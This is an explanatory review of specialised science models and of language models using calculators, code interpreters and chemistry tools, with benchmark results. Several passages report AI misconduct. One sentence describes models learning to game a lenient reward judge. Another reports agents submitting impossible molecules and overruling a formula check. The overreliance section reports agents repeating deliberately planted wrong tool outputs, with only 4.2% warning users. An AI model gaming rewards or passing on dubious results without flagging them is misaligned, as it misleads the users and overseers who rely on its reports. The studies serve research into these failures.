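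During training, ether0 also lost Mistral-Small's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. The team expects it to do poorly outside organic chemistry, for instance on crystal structures.

### P1 and olympiad physics

*P1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained two physics models on 5,065 problems from past olympiads and competition textbooks. It used only reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length. Before training, the smaller Qwen3 model tried every problem 88 times, and the team dropped the problems it never solved and those it solved more than 70% of the time. The reward was the share of a problem's answers that were right, so three correct answers out of four earned 0.75.

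An algebra program compared the formulas, so P/(3√6) and √6P/18 would count as the same answer, unlike on PHYBench. The team used an LLM judge to track progress but not to give rewards. This removes one way to game the rewards, since a model in training can learn to write whatever a lenient judge accepts.

The table compares the larger model with others on HiPhO's thirteen contests from 2024 and 2025.

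| Model | IPhO 2025 | Average of 13 contests | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, before training | 17.1 | 33.5 | 10 |
| P1-235B | 21.2 | 35.9 | 12 |
| P1-235B with PhysicsMinions | 23.2 | 38.4 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 37.7 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 22.3 | 37.4 | 11 |

P1-235B was the first open-weight model to reach gold level on the IPhO 2025 theory paper. That result probably overstates the effect of training. Training raised the model's score by 14% of the available marks on IPhO 2025 but by an average of about 4% on the other twelve contests, and on two of those it did slightly worse than before. Chen and colleagues followed the IPhO 2025 score throughout training, so it may have influenced their choices. A cleaner result comes from the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, where human markers gave the model 227 points out of 320 and the best student scored 199.

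PhysicsMinions is a program that runs several copies of the model. One writes a solution and another revises it. Two more check it, one for constants and units and the other for logic and calculation. If either finds a fault, the solution goes back for revision, and the program accepts it only after it passes two rounds of checks in a row. This raised the average by 2.5 points, as much as reinforcement learning had.

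Unlike ether0, P1 did not lose general ability in training. The smaller P1 model beat its starting model on every mathematics, coding and general science benchmark the team tried, and the larger one improved on average and on most of the benchmarks. The two projects differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that olympiad solutions resemble the general reasoning the Qwen3 models already did, whereas ether0 learned to answer almost everything with a molecule. Physics olympiads also rely on a fairly small set of principles, so P1's training probably improved how the models work through problems more than it added knowledge.

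### Specialised and general models in 2026

General models soon passed P1, and in 2026 the best came close to full marks on the IPhO 2025 paper. *P1-VL*, a later version of P1 that can read diagrams, averaged 39.3 on the thirteen contests in February 2026, behind Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. With PhysicsMinions it reached 40.9, just above GPT-5.2's 40.6. Training on physics brought an open-weight model close to the frontier but no lasting lead. A shortage of problems may be part of the reason. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) explores generating more problems from simulators, which can also compute the answers.

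The evidence from chemistry is less clear, because ether0 was compared with models from early 2025 and before. General models have since improved greatly at building molecules, as their MedChemBench scores show. Running current models on ether0's held-out problems would show how much of its lead remains. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) argued in *ether0*, their announcement of the model, that problems needing specialised scientific intelligence will need models trained on those problems. The olympiad results count against that argument, at least for subjects that textbooks cover well.

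Gene expression is the strongest case for training a model on one science. PertReason's small trained model scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol in this area. The answers come from measurements in particular cells, which general reasoning can't supply and published text may not describe. The lead also partly reflects access to data, because GPT-5.6 Sol was not trained on those experiments.

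## Calculators and code interpreters

Besides domain fine-tuning, another way to reduce errors is to leave the model unchanged and let it use a tool for part of the work. A calculator evaluates one expression at a time, and a code interpreter runs a whole program. Both do arithmetic far more reliably than a language model, so they should remove many execution errors, but setup errors should be harder to remove this way.

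### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so another program, the host, has to do the computing. The host first lists the available tools in the prompt, along with the format for requesting them. In the example of the 2 kg block that slides down a slope into a spring, a model with a calculator writes its working until it needs the net force down the slope, then writes a request containing `2 * 9.81 * (0.5 - 0.2 * 0.866)`. The host pauses the model, evaluates the expression and appends the result, 6.41, to the text. The model then continues as if it had written the number itself. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

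A code interpreter works in the same cycle. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the model writes some reasoning and a program in each round, building on the question and all the earlier reasoning, programs and outputs. The interpreter returns error messages the same way as results, so the model can correct a faulty program and run it again.

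With a calculator, the model still has to set up the energy equation for the block and solve the quadratic. A code interpreter can take over more of the work. The model can enter F(d + x) = ½kx² into a symbolic algebra library and get the formula for x. It can also skip the equation and integrate numerically, with a loop that follows the block in steps of a hundred-thousandth of a second:

```
from math import sin, cos, radians
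m, k, g, mu, a = 2, 400, 9.81, 0.2, radians(30)
x, v, dt = -1.5, 0, 0.00001
while v >= 0:
    force = m*g*(sin(a) - mu*cos(a)) - k*max(x, 0)
    v = v + force/m*dt
    x = x + v*dt
print(x)
```

Each pass through the loop calculates the force, updates the speed and moves the block, and the loop stops when the block comes to rest. The program prints 0.236, the correct compression in metres. The same loop would work for a spring whose stiffness changed as it compressed, where the quadratic would no longer apply. Having a model write its solution as a program goes back to two methods from 2022 and 2023, Program of Thoughts and PAL (program-aided language models).

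### Scores with and without tools

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, measured how tools affect models' accuracy on problems that a program generates afresh, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The problems range from arithmetic on lists of numbers, through number sequences, to puzzles such as Sudoku and the Towers of Hanoi. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three levels of difficulty.

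| Model | No tools | Code interpreter | Code, calculator and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 57.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% |

Web search made almost no difference, so the calculator probably accounts for most of the gain in the last column. That gain is 4 points for GPT-5 and 24 for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models. An interpreter can compute anything a calculator can, so GPT-5-nano must have had trouble using the interpreter. This fits a related result, in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B used its tools successfully 41.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5.

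GPT-5 scored 50.3% on the hard puzzles without tools and 71.7% with all of them. Short programs can solve these puzzles at the sizes tested, and BeyondBench uses such programs to check the answers. The remaining errors must come from steps other than the computing, such as turning the puzzle into a program or reading the result back. Small differences in these figures are unreliable, because Gemini's scores on the medium and hard problems differ by about five points from those in the study's main results, although the overall average is the same. The problems also contain no science, so models cannot fail by misreading a physical situation.

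A code interpreter gave a similar gain on science problems. *SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) collected about 1,000 olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a numerical answer and a program that recalculates it when the numbers in the question change. Each model answered the original version and five versions with random new numbers. With the interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 30.20% to 40.19%.

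Most of that gain came on the problems with new numbers. Code added 3.7 points on the original versions (46.1% to 49.8%) and 11.3 on the altered ones (27.0% to 38.3%). Contest problems tend to use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and random numbers make it harder. The model may also have remembered some of the original answers, which is what Zhou and colleagues set out to detect. With the new numbers, Gemini's score fell 19 points without code and 11.5 with it. If the interpreter did all the arithmetic correctly, the 11.5-point drop must have another cause, such as remembered answers or combinations of numbers that make no physical sense. In the block problem, a friction coefficient of 0.7 would keep the block from sliding.

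SciDA also sorted the wrong answers of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o by hand. Outside biology, at least two thirds were calculation errors. PhysElite, which marked olympiad solutions step by step, attributed only 6% of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers to numerical slips. The categories differ, because SciDA counts confused units and insufficient precision as calculation errors. SciDA's altered versions also use random numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Numbers from a laboratory are rarely tidy either, so these versions are probably the better guide to how much code helps in practice.

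The closest evidence for the frontier models of 2026 comes from the Yale-led audit of physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same on two of the three corrected sets where neither had tools, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored far higher on CritPt, where only it could run code. CritPt's research-style problems are also much harder, so tools may explain only part of the lead. Running the same model on CritPt with and without an interpreter would show how much tools help.

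### Quantum problems where code seemed to hurt

Rithvik (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics*, tested 15 models on 20 multiple-choice tasks, and repeated the five numerical tasks with the models able to run Python up to ten times. With Python, average accuracy on those five tasks rose from 42.2% to 46.7%, while the amount of text the models processed tripled. Code raised accuracy by 28.9 points on a task about an oscillating particle but lowered it by 15.6 points on one about a decaying atom.

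The question asks for the chance of finding the atom in its higher-energy state after a very long time. The atom starts in that state and can drop to the lower one by emitting light, but nothing pushes it back up, so the answer is zero. A model can reason this out in one sentence, but if it writes code, it has to express the equation for the atom's state as matrices and either step it through time or solve for the final state. According to Rithvik, the models' programs went wrong by dividing time into steps badly or by using a faulty method for the final state.

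Such errors are easy to make. The atom's chance of still being in the higher state falls as e^(−t/2), so a program that stops at t = 5 prints 0.08, which matches none of the four options. A program that transposes the emission matrix makes the atom absorb energy instead of losing it, and prints 1.00, which is one of the options.

These percentages come from small samples. Each task had 45 answers without code, from three runs of 15 models, and only 15 with code. Three of the models in the code run also differed from those in the runs without code, and two of those three were much smaller than the models that later replaced them. On the atom task, the score fell from 37 of 45 without code to 10 of 15 with it, so two or three more right answers with code would have erased the drop.

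There is a more serious problem with the answer key. The table compares the official answers with the answers to the questions as printed.

| Task | Right without code | Right with code | Official answer | Answer to the printed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating particle | 11 of 45 | 8 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.865 |
| Particle meeting a barrier | 5 of 45 | 1 of 15 | 0.54 | about 0.36 |
| Two linked particles | 21 of 45 | 8 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.866 |
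| Energy of a rotor | 21 of 45 | 8 of 15 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Decaying atom | 37 of 45 | 10 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The oscillator task gives a particle's starting state, a bell-shaped wave of width σ = 1.5 centred at x₀ = 2.5, and asks for the chance that the particle is above its lowest energy level. The standard result is

1 − [2σ/(1 + σ²)] × exp[−x₀²/(1 + σ²)] = 1 − 0.923 × 0.146 = 0.865

In the task about two entangled particles, the two parts of the starting state have the same energy, so the strength of the entanglement stays at its starting value, which the study itself gives as 0.866. The closest option is 0.83, so a model that wrote a perfect program would probably choose it and be marked wrong.

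The models may have seen different wording from the printed questions, which would explain how eight of them reached 0.71 with code. If they saw the printed wording, the 28.9-point gain measures agreement with a wrong answer. On the two tasks whose official answers are correct, the models were right 58 times out of 90 (64%) without code and 18 times out of 30 (60%) with it. The study plausibly explains how code can go wrong but gives little evidence about how often it helps.

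### How much perfect calculation could add

PhysElite's error counts give a rough ceiling on what tools could add in olympiad physics. Claude Opus 4.6 got 71.9% of the answers wrong, and in the sample of those, 6% came from numerical slips and 18% from algebra. Perfect arithmetic would therefore add at most

0.06 × 71.9 = 4.3 points

and perfect algebra as well would bring the total gain to

0.24 × 71.9 = 17.3 points

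The score would rise from about 28% to about 45%, which is still below the 48.5% that the students' best attempts achieved.

The calculation assumes that the 100 answers are representative of all the wrong ones. With a sample of that size, the true share of arithmetic and algebra errors could plausibly be from 16% to 32%, which would make the total gain 11 to 23 points. The calculation also assumes that every answer had a single flaw, that removing the flaw makes the answer match the reference, and that the model uses its tools without introducing new mistakes. If any of these three assumptions fails, the estimate is too high. PhysElite uses all-or-nothing marking, so fixing one slip will often not be enough, and some of its reference answers are faulty.

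The ceiling could also be too low, because it assumes that code fixes only calculation errors. A further 13% of the wrong answers were unfinished solutions, and an interpreter might let the model finish some of them by saving it work. Correcting all of them would add another 9 points.

With SciDA's original numbers, code added 3.7 points, close to the lower figure, the 4.3 points for perfect arithmetic, though the model and the mix of subjects were different.

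### A wrong model of the situation, computed exactly

About two thirds of PhysElite errors were setup errors. Suppose a model writes the program for the block but assumes that only the spring acts on it after contact. This changes one line, making the force `-k*x` whenever x is positive. The program runs without an error and prints 0.219, the same wrong answer a solver gets on paper by forgetting the extra descent. More decimal places or smaller time steps would only bring the result closer to the wrong value.

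A model can still use code to check its setup. A solver who writes the energy equation has to remember that gravity and friction keep acting during the compression. In a simulation, those forces keep acting unless the solver removes them. Comparing the two answers would expose a forgotten force, provided the solver didn't make the same mistake in both.

A model with an interpreter will not necessarily use it this way. GPT-5.6-Sol could run code when it misapplied the centre-of-mass rule to the exploding shell. A program that followed each fragment to the ground would have shown that the rule failed. The model presumably treated the rule as a settled textbook result and so did not check it.

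### When code output replaces the argument

A correct number from a program can also hide a missing argument. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka call this "tool-induced myopia". They studied it in competition mathematics, where a solution is supposed to show why the answer must be right. In one of their examples, a model without tools derives the smallest possible value of a quantity step by step. The same model with a code interpreter tries many cases and reports the smallest value it found. Both answers are correct, but only the derivation rules out a smaller value.

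A program can test many cases and still miss an exception. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole n from 0 to 39, so a model whose program tested only those forty values might conclude that the pattern always holds. At n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Similarly, the condensed matter question that GPT-5.6-Sol missed depended on the single case where electrons cannot hop at all, and a program that sampled hopping strengths at random would almost never draw exactly zero.

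The team built a set of 1,679 problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without an interpreter, and GPT-5 acted as judge. The figures below are averages over the seven models. The last three measures cover only solutions with a correct final answer.

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
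| Judge preferred this solution | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Steps of the reference solution missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Score from a model trained to mark steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Using code made the models' answers more accurate but their reasoning slightly worse. Accuracy rose most for o4-mini, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Arithmetic and algebra errors became rarer, but unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all the models. The more tool calls a solution used, the worse it generally compared with the version written without tools.

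These differences are small and may come partly from how the team compared solutions. The models solved more problems with code, and the extra problems may have been harder, which would make a weak step in their solutions more likely. The pattern also has exceptions. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, yet the judge preferred its solutions with code 58.6% of the time. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 suspicious solutions themselves and found the failure in 54.3% of them. They had picked the ten worst-looking cases for each model, so the rate among ordinary solutions must be lower.

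Two remedies were tested on GPT-4.1. When the model was instructed to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. When the model was instead trained on pairs of solutions, one with a full argument and one that relied on code output, the judge preferred its new solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%.

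When a physics problem asks only for a number, a careful simulation is a legitimate method, and an answer such as 0.236 doesn't need a proof. The missing argument matters more when the answer is a general claim, such as that a material superconducts under every allowed condition.

### What distinguishes effective use of code

A model that can run code has to decide how much of a problem to solve with it. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes using code as a calculator within a written argument from turning the whole problem into a program. Either approach can fail. Asked for 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), a model that computed the factorials in Python and divided them got an overflow error, because Python's ordinary division produces a floating-point number and the result was too large for one. Cancelling the common factors in text first and computing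 the remaining product in Python worked. Python's whole-number division would also have worked. Asked for the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π, a model that checked the digits a few at a time reached its length limit. A single program that scanned them found 5926535897.

The team trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions of both kinds, then trained it to prefer the kind that suited each problem. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the model solved two (6.6%) using code after the first stage and eight (26.7%) after the second. The larger figures the study highlights, 26.7% and 50.0%, are the shares of answers that contained any code, right or wrong.

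Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked instead at what strong and weak models do between runs of code. They compared three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematical and logical puzzles. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. All three often split problems into smaller parts, but Qwen3-8B also checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44% of them, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama. These habits would catch an implausible result like the 1.00 for the decaying atom.

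Three models are too few to show that the habits cause the higher scores, so Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tried to teach models the habits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite training solutions to include checking, changing course, setting subgoals and working backwards, then compared models trained on the rewritten solutions with models trained on the originals. After reinforcement learning, the habits raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three mathematics tests from 44.7% to 49.5% and that of its coding version from 51.6% to 52.8%. The coding version's wrong answers also became shorter, which suggests that it wasted less reasoning on failed attempts. But the average of Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, fell from 74.0% to 65.6%, perhaps because the rewritten solutions replaced a way of reasoning that already worked well. When the team repeated the first stage of training on the version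 of Qwen3-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the habits improved the average by about 7%.

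## Chemistry software as a tool, and answers taken from faulty tools

A code interpreter can run any program a model writes, but no short program can work out a compound's price or predict what two molecules will form when they react. Chemistry software can help with such questions, but some tools are more reliable than others. Structure tools such as RDKit, which count a molecule's atoms and check its bonds, rarely make mistakes on valid input. Lookup tools fetch recorded facts and are only as reliable as the database and the search. Predictors, mostly neural networks trained on past experiments, estimate properties and outcomes such as a drug's side effects or a reaction's product, and they are often wrong.

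### One question, three tools

A chemist asks an agent how much aspirin 10.0 g of salicylic acid can make with plenty of acetic anhydride. The agent calls a lookup tool, which turns the two names into SMILES strings, `OC(=O)c1ccccc1O` and `CC(=O)OC(C)=O`. It passes both to a reaction predictor, which returns aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. A structure tool then gives the mass of one mole of each substance, 138.12 g for salicylic acid and 180.16 g for aspirin. Each molecule of the acid makes one of aspirin, so the most the chemist can get is

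10.0 × 180.16 / 138.12 = 13.0 g

The agent can also use the structure tool to check the predictor. The starting molecules, C₇H₆O₃ and C₄H₆O₃, together contain C₁₁H₁₂O₆. Subtracting aspirin, C₉H₈O₄, leaves C₂H₄O₂, which matches acetic acid, the expected by-product. If the predictor had returned methyl salicylate, C₈H₈O₃, the leftover atoms would be C₃H₄O₃, which is not an expected by-product of this reaction. But if the predictor had attached the new group to the acid end of the molecule, giving `CC(=O)OC(=O)c1ccccc1O`, the check would miss the error because that product has the same atoms as aspirin, and the agent would report 13.0 g of the wrong compound.

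### ChemToolAgent with and without its tools

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested whether tools like these make a model better at chemistry. Their agent has 29 tools: 23 for molecules, two for reactions, and four general ones, including a Python interpreter and web search. It improves on ChemCrow, an earlier agent with 18 tools that its developers had assessed on only 14 tasks. They ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the 29 tools on 700 specialised problems about particular molecules and reactions, and on 386 general exam-style questions from school to graduate level.

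| Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from a SMILES string | 8% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Starting materials for a product | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| MMLU chemistry (school and college) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| SciBench chemistry (college calculations) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
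| GPQA chemistry (graduate) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

On the two reaction tasks, the agents scored almost the same as specialised prediction models do without a language model, 78% and 42%. The language model's role was to pick the right tool and copy out the result.

On the exam questions, tools lowered the score in five of six comparisons. The larger drops were five to seven questions each, so any one of them could be luck, but the direction is fairly consistent. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where it often used Python for the calculations. Part of the loss may come from the models being unfamiliar with the tools. After seeing five worked examples, Claude scored 82.9% on the MMLU questions with tools and 78.6% without them, although GPT-4o still did slightly worse with tools.

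A chemist and two PhD students classified the errors that GPT-4o made when using tools. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of 102 errors came from the tools, mainly the neural-network predictors. On the MMLU questions, more than 90% of 64 errors came from faulty reasoning, usually a mistake partway through a sound method.

In one such question, the agent had to find what remains after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. Python correctly gave 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.00626 moles of bromine. Two rubidium atoms react with each bromine molecule, so the reaction uses only 0.00585 moles of bromine and leaves some over. The agent calculated this figure, noted that it was less than the amount supplied, and still concluded that the bromine would run out first.

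In another case the tool was wrong. The question was which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity, the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. The agent first recalled the trend across the periodic table, which points to calcium. Then a web search returned silicon, with a value of 134 kilojoules per mole, and the agent gave that answer.

Tools can also fail because of how an agent calls them. On a question about a drug's side effects on the liver, one agent typed "SMILES:" in front of the molecule, and the predictor rejected the input. The agent then turned to a general tool that runs the same language model again. It gave that tool a vague description of the compound, received a list of possible liver problems, and answered yes when the correct answer was no.

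Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracts a model from the chemistry. That would explain the slips, but they did not test it.

### The comparison with newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now more than two years old. Liu, Li and colleagues (November 2026) made a similar comparison in *Crucible*, using fourteen recent open-weight models and 75 chemistry tools. Their 1,078 tasks include designing molecules, planning syntheses, calculating energies and identifying compounds from spectra. With tools, every model's score at least doubled. The best model, GLM-5.3, rose from 23.9% to 54.5%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, from 14.8% to 30.2%.

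The test's design makes a small part of that gain inevitable. Fifty tasks require the agent to choose and run experiments, which it can't do without tools, but they account for only about 1.5 points of GLM-5.3's 31-point gain. Crucible has no exam questions, so it updates only the first half of the 2024 result, and it remains unclear whether the drop on general questions persists.

Many of the remaining failures came after the software had run correctly. In one spectrum task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next preferred a structure that a tool had shown to have the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a structure with the right formula second. Seven design tasks asked for a molecule that could not exist, and in 90 of 98 attempts the agents submitted a molecule anyway. However, Crucible counts a synthesis route as correct only if it matches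 the original patent, and the two DeepSeek models lost more credit for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable ones.

The newest models need tools less for reading molecules. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, August 2026) found that frontier models without tools generally did well on questions such as a molecule's weight or number of rings. Predicting whether a reaction would work was much harder. The test used unpublished results from the researchers' own laboratory, half successes and half failures, in eight types of reaction. A simple statistical model trained on the laboratory's data beat all twelve language models on seven types, and only Claude Opus 5 beat it on the eighth. Training on data from the same laboratory gave the simple model an advantage, but a specialised tool is supposed to provide that kind of advantage.

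Longer reasoning cannot always replace a tool. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry that call for a simulator. Models without one scored 27.0% to 42.0%, while always picking the most common answer letter would score 31.5%.

But more tool calls do not always mean better results. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tested whether agents could find suppliers' prices and calculate the cost of a reaction's ingredients. Models that made more calls on average did better, yet most frontier models made more calls in failed runs than in successful ones. The agents often kept requesting quotes without choosing a pack to buy.

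### Wrong outputs planted in tools

The electron affinity case raises the question of how often an agent accepts a tool's wrong output when it could have answered correctly alone. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by tampering with the tools given to fourteen models. The tasks were general, and none were specifically about chemistry.

In the web search task, a language model rewrote the results of each search to contain a wrong answer. An agent asked who the German chancellor is might find pages naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, or "11". In the code task, the agent had to do a single calculation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The researchers multiplied every number that the agent's program printed by a fixed factor, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign. In the third task, another language model summarised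 documents for the agent, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.

| Planted error | Right without the tool | Used the wrong output | Used it where right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: unrelated answer | 54.7% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Summary: one claim replaced | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code: size wrong by 1% to 100% | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
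| Code: size wrong by more than 100% | 85.3% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The last column is the best measure of overreliance because it covers cases where the tool replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The averages hide large differences between models. With the smaller code errors, the four GPT models gave up correct answers on 49% to 60% of the calculations they could do alone, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7%. On a smaller version of the search test, four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

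Six models used 40.2% of the wrong numbers returned by a code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. In the tool version, the prompt also instructed the models to run code, which may explain some of the difference.

The models often detected the problem. In runs that ended with the wrong code output, the two Qwen reasoning models had noted something odd 88% and 96% of the time, and had written down the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across the search and code tests, however, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated wrong content included a warning to the user.

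Trusting a tool is still usually sensible. When the tools returned correct results, the same six models answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the calculations correctly, compared with about 53% and 86% without tools. If a wrong output always produces a wrong answer, a model that trusts its search tool completely outperforms one without search until about 44% of the results are wrong. For code, the limit is about 14%. The models should therefore keep using their tools but learn to recognise bad outputs.

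Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on the six models, with modest results.

| Instruction | Search: right with correct results | Search: used wrong output | Code: used wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare the output with what you know | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

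Comparing outputs with the models' own knowledge reduced overreliance most in search, but it also made models reject some correct results, which checking with further calls did not. Labelling search results as low-reliability cut the use of wrong answers from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training helped little, and some kinds also made the models worse at using correct results.

### Correct outputs that models ignore

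Xu, Ji and colleagues (*When to Trust Tools?*, April 2026) found the opposite failure, in which models ignore correct tool output. They studied small open models that had learned to run code while solving competition mathematics. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's own reasoning disagreed with the code output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model kept its own result. For every model and test in the study, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output.

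One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which has its minimum, 16 + 1 = 17, at x² = 16. The code returned 17, but the model had already reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Yang and colleagues set one-step calculations and told the models to use the tool. In competition problems, a model has usually worked out much of the solution before it runs any code, and its programs may often be wrong, so it has some reason to doubt their output.

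Xu and colleagues propose using the model's confidence in its own program to decide. As a model writes code, it assigns a probability to each piece of text, and their method combines the highest probability at each of the n positions into one score:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A single low value lowers this kind of average more than it lowers an ordinary one. Three pieces at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give 0.83, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary average. If C is above a threshold, the method inserts a message telling the model to accept the output. Otherwise, the message tells the model to use the output to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average scores on five mathematics tests rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, without further training.

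The method evaluates the program, not the tool that runs it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the executor could return false numbers even when the program was correct. A model would write a correct program with high confidence, so the method would lead it to accept the wrong result. The method is useful for code that a model writes itself, but it does not protect against a faulty database or reaction predictor.

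### Checks that catch a bad result

Tools prevent miscounted atoms, arithmetic errors and many invented facts, but they introduce other errors. An agent can pick the wrong tool, misread a correct result or combine correct steps in an invalid order (*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, 2025). A user can catch some of these errors without repeating the work.

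Checking units helps when an agent misreads a correct output. ChemToolAgent's solubility predictor returns the logarithm of the solubility in moles per litre. If it returns −1.8 for aspirin, the solubility is 10^(−1.8), or 0.016 moles per litre (about 2.9 grams per litre). An agent that read −1.8 as grams per litre would report a negative solubility, which is impossible.

Each of the larger planted code errors at least doubled or halved the result, so a rough estimate, accurate to within a factor of two, would have exposed them all. Knowing the expected sign would have exposed half of the smaller ones. Finding the rest requires a second calculation.

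Counting atoms would have caught the rubidium mistake. For the bromine to run out first, the reaction would have needed 0.0125 moles of rubidium, and only 0.0117 were available. But a check helps only if the agent acts on it, and in the Crucible spectrum task the agent overruled one. A program that rejected any structure with the wrong formula would have blocked that answer. It would still let through the most common error in that part of the benchmark, a structure with the right formula but the wrong arrangement of atoms.

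The silicon answer passes all three checks, because 134 kilojoules per mole is the right value for silicon in the right units. Looking up calcium separately would have settled the question, since its electron affinity is only about 2 kilojoules per mole. A second source is also the best defence against a wrong compound or a wrong predicted product, if it does not use the same database or model as the first.

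Testing a tool on a problem with a known answer is a better check than running it again, because a consistent fault will produce the same wrong answer each time. In the code study, the factor stayed the same for every run of a given problem, so a program that printed 1 would have returned the factor itself.
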